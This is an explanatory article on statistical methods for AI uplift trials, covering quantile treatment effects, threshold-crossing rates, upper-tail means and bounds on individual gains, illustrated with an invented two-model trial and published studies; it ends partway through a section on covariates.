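# Quantile treatment effects with machine-learning covariate adjustment in trials of AI uplift

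## What an uplift trial measures, and how an average can hide large gains

A quantile treatment effect is the difference in outcome between two groups in an experiment at the same rank, such as between their medians or their 95th percentiles. Statisticians have used it since the 1970s to study treatments that may do more for some people than for others. Using covariates, which are facts about each participant recorded before the experiment, such as a skill test score, can make the estimate more precise. Recent methods use a machine-learning model to turn those covariates into predictions.

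An uplift trial randomly assigns participants to work on a task with or without an AI model, then compares how well the two groups do. It measures whether access to the model changes what people can do, whereas most AI evaluations score the model's own answers on a fixed test. The usual result is the difference in average performance between the groups, which can be small even when the model greatly improves the performance of a few participants. Quantile treatment effects are one way to look for such gains.

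### Two arms and a lottery

The simplest uplift trial has two arms. Participants in the AI arm get the model, and participants in the control arm do the same task with whatever else the experimenters allow, often internet search. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed were randomized trials with at least these two arms. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Some control participants had only basic search, while others had different software or human experts to consult, so an effect is always relative to what the control arm had.

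The word "uplift" causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that it implies an improvement, although a treatment's effect can be zero or negative, and that organizations use it differently. Some use it for any gain in human performance from AI, others use it specifically for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next.

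Each participant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score they would get with the AI, and Y(0) is the score they would get without it. The individual effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes it, because each person works in only one arm.

Uplift trials assign people to arms at random because letting them choose could bias the comparison. Skilled or ambitious participants might prefer to have the AI, and the AI arm would then score higher even if the model were useless. With random assignment, the people in the AI arm are a random sample of everyone in the trial, so their scores show roughly what scores would look like if everyone had the AI. The control arm does the same for scores without it. The arms still differ by chance, and the standard error measures how large those differences are likely to be.

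*Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Byambadalai, Oka and Yasui, 2024) states the conditions formally. Assignment must be independent of the potential outcomes and the covariates, and every arm must have an assignment probability strictly between 0 and 1. The experimenters control both of these conditions. They only partly control a further one, that one person's assignment must not change another person's score. A participant who passes the model's answers to a friend in the control arm violates it.

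The average treatment effect is the mean outcome if everyone had the AI minus the mean outcome if no one had it:

ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The difference between the arms' mean scores estimates the average of the individual effects, because a difference of means equals the mean of the differences. This holds even though no individual effect can be observed.

### From the average to the whole distribution

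Random assignment gives the experimenters much more than two means. The same argument applies to the share of people who score at most 40, or at most 70, or at most any other level. The distribution function F(y) collects these shares: it is the share of people whose outcome is at most y. Write F₁ for the distribution of scores with the AI and F₀ for the distribution without it. Then, for every y,

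share of the AI arm scoring at most y → P(Y(1) ≤ y) = F₁(y)

where the arrow means that the left side approaches the right as the trial grows. The control arm estimates F₀ in the same way.

A quantile reverses the question. Instead of fixing a score and asking what share of people fall at or below it, one fixes a share τ and asks for the score. Formally, the quantile F⁻¹(τ) is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least τ. The median is the quantile at τ = 0.5 and the 95th percentile is the quantile at τ = 0.95. The quantile treatment effect at rank τ is

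QTE(τ) = F₁⁻¹(τ) − F₀⁻¹(τ)

The quantile effect at τ is estimated by sorting the scores in each arm and taking the difference between the scores at rank τ. On a graph of the two distribution functions, it is the horizontal gap between the curves at height τ. The vertical gap at a score y is the difference between the arms in the share of people who scored y or less. If the experimenters fixed y in advance as a level that matters, then 1 − F(y), the share of people in an arm who score above y, is that arm's threshold-crossing rate.

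The average treatment effect equals the average of the quantile effects over all ranks from 0 to 1. An average gain of 3 points could therefore come from a gain of 3 points at every rank, or from almost no gain at most ranks and a large gain at the top.

### Why misuse assessment looks at the top

For many purposes the average is the right number. A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool for its call center cares about total output, which is the average output per worker multiplied by the number of workers.

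Dangerous tasks differ because most of the harm comes from completing them. Someone who understands a little more but still fails adds little to the risk. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the concern as models that help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, or that assist highly skilled actors. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. The important question for such a decision is how many people, if any, go from being unable to complete the task to being able to. Paskov and colleagues likewise note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behavior rather than on average effects.

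Some trials record whether each participant completes the task, so the average is the share who succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for instance, planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with an AI model. When full completion is too rare, slow or hazardous to observe, experimenters instead grade partial progress or written answers on a scale. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which reported mean gains of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point accuracy scale. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the paper called for research into which performance thresholds mean a real increase in risk. The average is harder to interpret for graded scores like these.

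### An invented example

The following trial and its two AI models are invented. The trial has 100 people per arm, somewhat more than most real trials. Participants attempt a task that graders score in points. Without AI, scores follow a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10. Experts decided beforehand that a score above 70 is the concern level, meaning that the person could plausibly complete the dangerous task.

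Model A adds 3 points to everyone's score. Model B adds 50 points to the scores of a random 6 percent of people and nothing to the rest. The average effect is the same, since 0.06 × 50 = 3.

The two models differ greatly in how many people score above the concern level of 70. Without AI, that level is four standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 person in 32,000 exceeds it. With model A, about 1 in 9,300 does, so a trial of this size would almost never include one. With model B, the transformed 6 percent have scores centered on 80, and 84 percent of them exceed 70, which is about 5 percent of the whole arm.

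The standard analysis divides the difference in means by its standard error and compares the ratio with about 2 (more exactly 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level). With model A, the standard deviation is 10 in both arms:

- standard error = √(10²/100 + 10²/100) = 1.41
- ratio = 3 / 1.41 = 2.1

Model B spreads the scores out. The variance in its arm is the original 100 plus 0.06 × 0.94 × 50² = 141, which makes 241 in all and a standard deviation of about 15.5:

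- standard error = √(241/100 + 100/100) = 1.85
- ratio = 3 / 1.85 = 1.6

These ratios use the true values, and the ratio from an actual trial would vary around them. If experimenters repeated the trial many times, the test would find a significant effect for model A in about 56 percent of the repetitions and for model B in about 36 percent. The test is more likely to flag model A, even though model A takes almost nobody past the concern level, because the few very high scores that make model B dangerous also inflate its standard error.

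Comparing the arms rank by rank gives a different picture. The table holds the true quantiles of each distribution, free of sampling error.

| Rank | Control score | Score with model A | Score with model B | Quantile effect of A | Quantile effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 30.0 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 75th percentile | 36.7 | 39.7 | 38.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 90th percentile | 42.8 | 45.8 | 47.2 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
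| 95th percentile | 46.4 | 49.4 | 70.3 | 3.0 | 23.9 |
| 99th percentile | 53.3 | 56.3 | 89.7 | 3.0 | 36.4 |

Model A's effect is 3 points at every quantile. Model B's effect is less than 1 point at the median but rises to 24 points at the 95th percentile and 36 at the 99th. The top 6 percent of ranks account for about 1.8 of the 3 points in Model B's average effect.

Model B raises the median even though 94 percent of people gain nothing, because the 6 percent who jump ahead leave their old places in the ranking and other people fill those places. The person at the middle of the whole arm stands at rank 0.50 / 0.94 = 0.532 among the people whom the model did not help, and the score at that rank is 30.8. The same shift accounts for nearly all of the 4.4-point effect at the 90th percentile. Above the 94th percentile, the people whom the model helped fill most of the ranks, and the effect is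 much larger. Every individual effect is either 0 or 50, so no participant gained 0.8 points or 24 points. *Causal Inference on Distribution Functions* (2021) cautions that a quantile effect is not in general a quantile of the individual effects.

Model A is harmless here because the participants' unaided scores are low. If those scores averaged 65 instead of 30, with the same spread, the same 3-point gain would raise the share of participants above the concern level from 31 to 38 percent.

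with the first two points, and to 42 percent with the third. A small average gain can matter a great deal for people who are already close to succeeding.

### Where the comparison of quantiles comes from

The idea goes back to two statisticians working in the 1970s, Kjell Doksum and Erich Lehmann. The usual model of a treatment at the time assumed that it shifts every response by the same amount, as model A does, so that one number describes it completely. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, asked what to do when no such number exists. He replaced the number with a function. If F is the control distribution and G the treatment distribution, the function is

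Δ(x) = G⁻¹(F(x)) − x

For a control score x with rank F(x), Δ is the score at that rank in the treatment group minus x. In the invented trial, a control score of 42.8 has rank 0.90. The score at that rank with model B is 47.2, so Δ is 4.4. Doksum showed that, for continuous distributions, Δ is essentially the only function that turns the control distribution into the treatment distribution when added to the control scores.

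Lehmann proposed the same model in 1974, as Koenker recounts in *Fundamentals of Quantile Regression* (2005). In it, the treatment adds an amount Δ(x) to the response of a person who would have scored x untreated. Taken literally, this requires everyone to keep their rank, which they don't in model B. The gap between the two distributions exists whether or not people keep their ranks.

### A welfare experiment in which the mean misled

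The best-known demonstration that this matters in practice comes from welfare policy. *What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) reanalyzed a Connecticut experiment that randomly assigned 4,803 welfare cases, 2,396 to a new program called Jobs First and 2,407 to the existing one. Jobs First let recipients keep their full benefits while earning up to the poverty line, but limited benefits to 21 months, with some exemptions and extensions.

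Economic theory predicted that these rules would affect people differently. Some women without jobs would start working, while some with higher earnings would cut their hours to qualify for benefits. Once the time limit took effect, some would lose more in benefits than they gained in wages.

In the last nine quarters of the study, after the limit had begun to bind, average income was $2,748 a quarter under Jobs First and $2,733 under the old program. The estimated mean effect was $14, with a standard error of $78. This average hid larger differences across the income distribution. The quantile effects were zero for the lowest 18 percentiles and negative for the next 24, with a largest loss of $300 a quarter. In the upper half, they were mostly positive and reached $300. Bitler and colleagues rejected chance as an explanation for both the largest loss (p = 0.022) and the largest gain (p =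 0.009).

The parallel with model B is imperfect because the two averages are small for different reasons. In Connecticut, gains and losses canceled, whereas model B lowers nobody's score but benefits few people.

Computing averages within subgroups, such as people with and without a high-school diploma, did not reveal the hidden effects in the welfare data. The quantile effects varied far more within the usual subgroups than the mean effects varied between them. In follow-up work, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes simulated earnings as if the program had changed them by a constant amount within each subgroup, and the simulation matched the observed quantile effects poorly. Subgroup averages would not help at all with model B, because its beneficiaries are a random 6 percent and the expected gain is therefore 3 points in every subgroup. Real beneficiaries may well have something in common, but the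 experimenters would need to have measured it.

Effects at the very top of the distribution are hard to estimate, even with a large sample. Bitler and colleagues had nearly 43,000 quarterly observations for the later period in the Connecticut data, but they left the 98th and 99th percentiles out of their graphs because the estimates there were too noisy. In an uplift trial with 100 people per arm, only about five participants in the AI arm score above its 95th percentile.

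## Choosing the quantity to estimate

Experimenters who have estimated both distribution functions, F₁ with the AI and F₀ without it, still have to choose which comparison to report. Four comparisons are suited to finding a small group with large gains. The table gives the true value of each for the two invented models. Model A adds 3 points to everyone's score, and model B adds 50 points to the scores of a random 6 percent of people.

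| Quantity | Question it answers | Outcome scale it needs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile treatment effect at the 95th percentile | How much higher is the score at this rank with the AI? | Continuous, or close to it | 3.0 points | 23.9 points |
| Difference in threshold-crossing rates at 70 points | How many more people exceed the level that matters? | Any ordered scale, including pass/fail | 0.01 percentage points | 5.0 percentage points |
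| Difference in the mean of the top 5 percent | How much better are the best performers as a group? | Numerical, with every point worth the same | 3.0 points | 32.4 points |
| Share of people whose individual effect exceeds 20 points | How many people did the AI help a lot? | Numerical; with pass/fail, the share who pass only with the AI | 0 percent | 6 percent |

A randomized trial can estimate all of these except the share of people with large individual effects. That share depends on how each person would score both with and without the AI. Nobody observes both scores for the same person, so a trial can only put bounds on the share.

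### Quantile effects

The quantile effect suits finely graded outcomes where no particular score has special meaning. Experimenters must choose a quantile, but they don't have to decide which score is dangerous. Quantiles are also robust to outliers. If the best participant in an arm of 100 people had scored 900 instead of 90, the arm's 95th percentile would not change.

The choice of rank matters, though, because Model B's large gains show up only in about the top 6 percent of ranks. Experimenters who don't know in advance how large the helped group is could easily choose a rank that misses it.

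Quantile effects can miss a large difference between arms when many people share the same score. In the plan for the novice biology trial, the expected success rates were 18.8 percent with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with an AI model. If failure counts as 0 and success as 1, the median is 0 in both arms and the 95th percentile is 1 in both arms. The quantile effect is therefore zero at both ranks, even though the success rate would more than double. The effect equals 1 between ranks 0.596 and 0.812 and zero everywhere else.

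A coarse rubric causes a similar problem. Suppose graders give whole-number scores from 0 to 5 and the AI arm has 100 people. If 90 of them score 3 or less, the 90th percentile is 3. If one of those 90 had scored 4 instead, the percentile would be 4, and the estimated effect would rise by one point, a fifth of the scale.

Byambadalai and colleagues call the quantile effect well-defined only for continuous outcomes. Taking the smallest score that reaches a given rank gives a number for any outcome, but that number can be uninformative, as in the pass/fail case, and it is hard to put a valid interval around it. Oka, Yasui and colleagues (2025), in *Regression Adjustment for Estimating Distributional Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, point out that the standard analysis of quantiles assumes the outcome has a density, meaning that scores spread out smoothly instead of piling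 up on a few values.

### Threshold-crossing rates

For a threshold c, the difference in threshold-crossing rates is

[1 − F₁(c)] − [1 − F₀(c)] = F₀(c) − F₁(c)

This measure works on any ordered scale. With pass/fail outcomes, it equals the difference in success rates, which is 21.6 percentage points under the biology trial's planning assumptions. It also does not depend on how graders space their points. If they made the step from 60 to 70 worth 30 points instead of 10, the same people would still exceed the same level of performance, but the quantile effect in points would change.

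When completing the task causes the harm, this quantity is usually preferable because it comes closest to the number of additional people who could complete it. It is a net figure that subtracts any people the AI pushes below the threshold from those it lifts above it.

A drawback of using a threshold is that researchers have to justify it. A good reason might be that experts judged, before seeing any data, that a person scoring at this level could plausibly finish the task, or that people known to be competent score about this much. A difference at a threshold chosen after seeing the results is much weaker evidence, because if researchers try enough thresholds, one will probably show a difference by chance.

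The importance of the exact threshold depends on where the scores lie. Under model B, the difference is 5.0 percentage points at a threshold of 70 and 5.9 at a threshold of 50, so choosing between those two would hardly affect the conclusion. At a threshold of 90 the difference falls to 1.0, because most of the transformed people score below 90. Experimenters can name several thresholds in advance, or estimate F₀(y) − F₁(y) at every y and mark the chosen threshold on the curve.

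For rubric scores and counts, it can also help to compare the share of people in each range of values. Oka and colleagues did this for doctor visits in an Oregon health insurance experiment and found that coverage lowered the probability of no visits by 6.6 percentage points and raised the probability of three to six. On a rubric, this would show whether an AI model moves people from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 5.

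### The mean of the top few percent

A threshold-crossing rate ignores how far above the threshold people score, and a quantile effect ignores everyone except those near one rank. The mean of the top few percent uses all of the highest scores. Finance researchers call it expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) defines it, for a continuous outcome with quantile function q, as

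v(τ) = E[Y | Y ≥ q(τ)] = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ q(α) dα, with α running from τ to 1

An arm's upper-tail mean is the average of its score quantiles above rank τ. With τ = 0.95, this is the mean score of the arm's top 5 percent. The difference between the two arms' upper-tail means is therefore the average of the quantile treatment effects over all ranks above τ.

The choice of rank matters less when we average the outcomes above it. The mean of the top 10 percent is 47.5 in the control arm and 68.5 with model B, a difference of 21.0 points, whereas the quantile effect at the 90th percentile is 4.4 points. An experimenter who guessed that the model helped 10 percent of people when it helped 6 percent would still see a large effect in the average.

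*Robust and Agnostic Learning of Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) describes the same quantity as the largest average outcome that any subgroup of that size could have. In each arm, that subgroup is the participants with the highest outcomes. These may be quite different kinds of people in the two arms, so the difference between the two averages is not the average gain of a fixed set of talented participants.

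This quantity requires a stronger assumption about the outcome than the others do. Because it averages the top scores in each arm, it only makes sense if ten extra points are worth the same at 80 as at 40, which is doubtful for many rubrics. With pass/fail outcomes, it cannot show a difference between arms once the success rate in both exceeds the chosen fraction. Under the biology trial's planning assumptions, for example, everyone in the top 5 percent of each arm succeeds. It is also unstable in small trials, because the top 5 percent of 100 people is five people and one extraordinary score can dominate their mean. It works best alongside a threshold-crossing rate, when the scores are numerical and it matters how good the best performers become.

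### The same scores from different individual gains

None of these comparisons measures the AI's effect on a particular person. The quantile effect at the 95th percentile compares the person who would rank there if everyone had the AI with the person who would rank there if no one did, and they may be different people.

The table below gives invented scores for five people under three accounts of how an AI model affected them. Each person's gain is in parentheses.

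| Person | Score without AI | With AI, if everyone keeps their rank | With AI, if it transforms one person | With AI, if it reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 (+10) | 80 (+70) | 80 (+70) |
| Q | 20 | 30 (+10) | 20 (0) | 50 (+30) |
| R | 30 | 40 (+10) | 30 (0) | 40 (+10) |
| S | 40 | 50 (+10) | 40 (0) | 30 (−10) |
| T | 50 | 80 (+30) | 50 (0) | 20 (−30) |

Under all three accounts, the scores without AI are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the scores with AI are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80. The average gain is 14 points, and the quantile effects are 10 points at the four lower ranks and 30 at the top. Researchers could not distinguish the three accounts using a trial of any size.

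However, they describe different events. If everyone keeps their rank, the person who gains most is T, who was already the best. If the AI changes only P's score, P goes from last place to first. The 30-point quantile effect at the top is then P's score with the AI minus T's score without it, and nobody gained 30 points. If the ranking reverses, two people score lower with the AI.

Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) showed in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* that even an ideal experiment generally determines the mean of the individual effects but not their median or distribution. The exception they discuss is a treatment that affects everyone equally.

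Quantile effects give a lower bound on how much the AI changes individual scores. In the table, the mean squared individual gain is 260 when everyone keeps their rank, 980 when one person changes and 1,380 when the ranking reverses. The mean squared quantile effect is 260 in every case. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) gives the general result that the mean squared quantile effect never exceeds the mean squared individual effect. If the true quantile effects differ across ranks, the individual effects must differ too. The reverse does not hold, since an AI model could help some people and hurt others while leaving every quantile unchanged.

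For misuse assessment, it often doesn't matter which account is correct. If the concern level is 70, one person in five exceeds it with the AI and nobody does without it under either account. Which account is correct matters when the decision depends on whether the AI made a capable person better or made a novice capable.

### Rank invariance

Rank invariance is the assumption that each person would have the same rank with the AI as without it, so someone who would be at the 95th percentile without it would also be at the 95th percentile with it. Under this assumption, the quantile effect at each rank is the effect on the person at that rank, and the share of ranks where the quantile effect exceeds 20 points is the share of people who gain more than 20 points. *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA* (Djebbari and Smith, 2008), a study of a Mexican cash transfer program, describes quantile effects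 under this assumption as "impacts at quantiles rather than on quantiles."

Even then, the quantile effect at the 95th percentile describes the people at that rank, who may not be the people with the largest gains. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2009) shows that quantile effects equal the quantiles of the individual effects only if people keep their ranks and the effects increase with rank. The second condition would not hold if an AI model mostly helped weak performers.

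Model B shows what goes wrong when analysts wrongly assume rank invariance. Its quantile effect exceeds 20 points at about the top 5.5 percent of ranks, so the analysts would conclude that about 5.5 percent of people gained more than 20 points, which is close to the true 6 percent. The model helped a random sample of people, who would have averaged 30 without it, but the analysts would conclude that everyone who gained more than 20 points would have scored at least 46 without it.

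Rank invariance requires people to keep exactly the same ranks when they get an AI model, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed data on 667 people who worked through math, physics and moral-reasoning problems alone and then with a language model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. It estimated each person's ability in both conditions, adjusting for question difficulty. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, with a 95 percent interval from 0.15 to 0.54. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to measure.

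Part of the explanation may be that working with AI is a separate skill. Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose prompts took account of what the model knew did better with it, while the association with performance without AI was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The AI also helped weaker performers most and reduced the spread in ability by 59 percent. When scores with the AI are close together, small differences in how people use it can change their ranking. The study used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so the exact correlation may not hold for the long practical tasks of an uplift trial.

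Participants' willingness to hand over the work could also change their ranking. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve board-game puzzles with an assistant that would reveal the best next move on request. A weak player who asks for the move and copies it can match a strong one. Players who directly requested solutions did somewhat worse on puzzles without the assistant (a correlation of −0.22). Because the unaided puzzles came second, this may partly reflect what those players failed to learn rather than their initial skill.

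Economists sometimes assume rank similarity instead, which lets ranks change at random but not systematically. *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2020) describes this assumption as reasonable in many contexts but "not innocuous." Researchers use it to estimate quantile effects when people choose their own treatment. An uplift trial doesn't need it for that purpose because assignment is random, and making the assumption would not let researchers interpret a quantile effect as any one person's gain.

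### Bounds on the share who gain a lot

Even without an assumption about ranks, the two distributions limit how many people can have large gains. In the five-person table, someone must receive the score of 80, and even T would gain 30 points from it, so at least one person gains more than 20 points. Trying every possible pairing shows that at most three do.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the general version of this problem, and G. D. Makarov solved it in the early 1980s. Fan and Park later worked out how to estimate the resulting Makarov bounds from a randomized trial. For continuous outcomes, the share of people who gain more than δ is

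- at least the largest value, over all y, of F₀(y − δ) − F₁(y), or zero if that is negative
- at most 1 minus the largest value, over all y, of F₁(y) − F₀(y − δ), or 1 if that largest value is negative

For model B, the lower bound on the share of people who gain more than δ = 20 points is highest at y = 74.5. Without the AI, 99.29 percent of people score at most 54.5, and with it, 95.75 percent score at most 74.5. However one pairs the scores, at least 99.29 − 95.75 = 3.54 percent of people must go from 54.5 or less to more than 74.5, a gain of more than 20 points.

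The upper bound comes from y = 39.7. With the AI, 78.4 percent of people score at most 39.7, and without it, 15.2 percent score at most 19.7. So at least 78.4 − 15.2 = 63.2 percent score above 19.7 without the AI and at most 39.7 with it. These people gain less than 20 points, so at most 36.8 percent gain 20 or more.

Even without sampling error, the distributions only narrow the share of people who gain more than 20 points to between about 3.5 and 37 percent. The true share is 6 percent.

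The upper bound is not very informative here. It is 40 percent for model A, which gives nobody more than 3 points. It would be 32 percent for a model that left the distribution unchanged, because unaided scores vary so much that many people could in principle rise by 20 points while others fell and took their places. The lower bound, which is zero for model A and 3.5 percent for model B, is much more useful, because a true lower bound above zero means that some people gained more than the set amount.

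Real applications produce similarly wide intervals. Heckman, Smith and Clements concluded in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (1997) that such classical inequalities are not very informative about the effects of social programs. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a field experiment, used the Makarov bounds and found that between 28 and 96 percent of borrowers benefited on one outcome.

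Analysts need a corrected formula for pass/fail and rubric outcomes. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) showed that the published bounds are wider than necessary when outcomes are discrete. The correction to the upper bound on the share who gain replaces F₀(y − δ) with the share of people who score strictly below y − δ. Under the biology trial's planning assumptions, the uncorrected formula gives an upper bound of 100 percent on the share of people whom the AI moves from failure to success. The true share cannot exceed the 40.4 percent who succeed with the AI, and the corrected upper bound equals that figure. The lower bound is the difference in success rates, 21.6 percent.

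Each bound also applies to only one size of gain. One pairing of scores can come arbitrarily close to the bound for gains above 20 points, and another can do so for gains above 30, but usually no single pairing does both. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) explains that a curve joining the bounds for every size of gain is not a possible distribution of gains.

Covariates can narrow the interval substantially. The analyst computes the bounds separately among people with the same covariates and then averages them, which rules out pairings between people whose covariates differ. Suppose a skill test explained half of the variance in unaided scores in the invented trial, and model B still helped a randomly chosen 6 percent of people. The interval would then narrow from 3.5 to 37 percent down to about 5.3 to 21 percent.

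Another way to narrow the interval is to assume something weaker than rank invariance. Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Distribution of Treatment Effects*, assume that people who would score higher in either condition tend to score higher in the other. With this assumption, they concluded that a substantial majority of students at a Massachusetts charter school gained in math. They regard violations as unusual, but a rare breakthrough like model B's violates the assumption. Somebody who scores 80 with model B would probably have scored about 30 without it, whereas somebody who scores 50 with it would almost certainly have scored 50 anyway. Experimenters looking for such breakthroughs should therefore not make this assumption.

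The share of people with large gains is the right target when the question is about individuals, such as how many people the AI helped or harmed. For most uplift trials, it is better as a secondary result than as the primary one, with the emphasis on its lower bound.

### Conditional average effects

A more common way to study differences between people is to estimate the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people with the same covariates x:

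CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Like the overall average effect, it requires no assumptions about ranks. It can show which kinds of people benefit, and none of the quantities in the first table can.

The conditional average effect can reveal only the differences that the measured covariates predict. An analyst cannot use it to identify the people whom model B helps, because they are a random 6 percent of participants. If they all came instead from the 12 percent with some particular training, the conditional average effect would be 25 points for people with that training and zero for everyone else. An analyst who had recorded the training could find this difference, but the 25 points would still be an average of the half who gained 50 and the half who gained nothing.

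Studies differ in how much of the variation in effects covariates capture. Djebbari and Smith found strong evidence that the effects of the Mexican program varied between subgroups, but only modest evidence that they varied further within them. But for an education program, Jeffrey Smith and other colleagues found that neither conventional nor machine-learning methods captured more than a small fraction of the variation in effects. They also rejected the hypothesis that students kept their ranks.

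Uplift trials usually have few participants and few covariates, so finding similar conditional average effects across subgroups is weak evidence that no small group gained a lot. Comparing the whole outcome distributions can reveal such a group even if nobody measured what its members have in common. With enough participants, experimenters can combine the two approaches by comparing threshold-crossing rates within a subgroup named in advance, such as people with relevant training.

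## Designing the trial so that rare large gains can be seen

Every comparison in the previous section requires some high scorers. If an AI model greatly helps only a few people, a small trial may include none of them, and no analysis of its data could detect their gains.

### How many participants

Suppose a share p of people would cross the concern level with the AI, and the AI arm has n people. Each of them stays below the level with probability 1 − p, so the chance that nobody crosses is

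P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Hypothetical model B adds 50 points to the scores of a random 6 percent of people, which moves about 5 percent of all people across the threshold. The table shows that rate and a lower one.

| People in the AI arm | Nobody crosses, true rate 5% | Nobody crosses, true rate 1% | Six or more cross, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 89% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | under 0.1% |
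| 77 | 2% | 46% | 19% |
| 150 | under 0.1% | 22% | 77% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | 5% | over 99% |

To keep the chance of seeing nobody from a rare group below 5 percent, n must be roughly 3/p, which is 59 people if the group makes up 5 percent of the population and 299 if it makes up 1 percent. The median sample size among the studies that Paskov and colleagues covered was 110 people. If a trial of that size had two equal arms, each arm would have 55 people and a 58 percent chance of including nobody from a 1 percent group.

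The last column matters because one success doesn't show that the AI caused it. If the AI had no effect and k people crossed in a trial with equal arms, the chance that all k were in the AI arm is about 1 in 2ᵏ. Except in very small trials, a two-sided Fisher's exact test (a standard test for comparing two success rates) needs six crossings in the AI arm and none in the control arm to reach p < 0.05. For an 80 percent chance of at least six crossings in the AI arm, each arm needs about 157 people if the true crossing rate with AI is 5 percent and about 790 if it is 1 percent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, which would require nine crossings in the AI arm and none in the control arm.

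Putting most people in the AI arm makes it more likely that somebody crosses the threshold, but it weakens the comparison between arms. If six of 150 people cross, the chance that all six are in the AI arm by luck is 1.4 percent with a 75–75 split and 8 percent with a 100–50 split.

These calculations need a guess at the true success rates, and expert guesses can be far too high. Active Site, the research organization behind the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, planned on about 75 people per arm because it expected success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with AI. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 percent. In the trial, 5 of 76 people succeeded with the internet alone and 4 of 77 with AI. At the control arm's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance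 of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A bigger trial is not always affordable. In lessons published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors put its cost at $1.9 million and said that four people had worked on it for over a year. Most of the cost was fixed, however, and he saw a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

### An outcome with room at the top

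A scale that is too short can also hide large gains. Suppose the invented task had a maximum score of 50. Everyone model B lifts to around 80 would then score 50, and model B's effect at the 95th percentile would shrink from 23.9 points to 3.6. Model A's effect there is 3.0, so the two models would look nearly the same. At the 99th percentile, both arms would score 50 and the effect would be zero.

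A floor causes the opposite problem. If almost everyone fails, a pass/fail outcome can't separate people who nearly finished from people who never started. The Active Site trial pre-registered an intermediate milestone for each task, but most of the milestones came late in the work. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI arm for 21 of them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also recommended measuring sub-tasks. The steps should extend to the hardest part of the task, because AI could help more people complete the early steps without bringing more people close to finishing.

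The guidelines recommend a pilot, which can reveal ceilings and floors before the trial starts. However, a pilot can't reliably measure a rare success rate. If the true rate were 5 percent, a pilot with 20 AI users would have a 36 percent chance of recording no crossings.

Time limits can also hide or create differences. In the Active Site trial, participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and those with AI completed one task about six days sooner on average. With a much earlier deadline, this gain in speed could look like a gain in ability. The deadline should therefore match the time people would have in the situation of concern, and experimenters should record when each person finishes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and collected participants' current best answers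 at regular intervals, which can show whether the highest scorers were still improving when time ran out.

Experimenters should choose the threshold, the ranks and the main comparison before they know which scores belong to which arm. Until then, they can still correct mistakes. Active Site lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial had ended but before unblinding, because the supplied materials had made the original threshold unrealistic. It also replaced a test that the small number of successes would have made unreliable. The researchers could not have known which arm either change would favor.

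Fixing the decision rule in advance doesn't help detect rare large gains if the rule uses only averages. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study with 527 participants that set its criteria before collecting data. To count as material uplift, a difference had to be statistically significant and the average gain at least 10 percent of the scale. On a 100-point scale, model B's average gain of 3 points would fall short, even though the model takes 5 percent of people past the concern level. If each person who benefited gained 50 points, a fifth of all participants would have to benefit for the average gain to reach 10.

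### What to measure before assignment

Experimenters need covariates for the assignment as well as for the analysis. The most useful ones are those that predict high scores. For most uplift trials, three are worth the effort:

- **Skill**, ideally from a short test resembling the main task, done without AI
- **Domain knowledge**, from a quiz as well as from courses and work history
- **Experience with AI**, including what the person has used it for and how often

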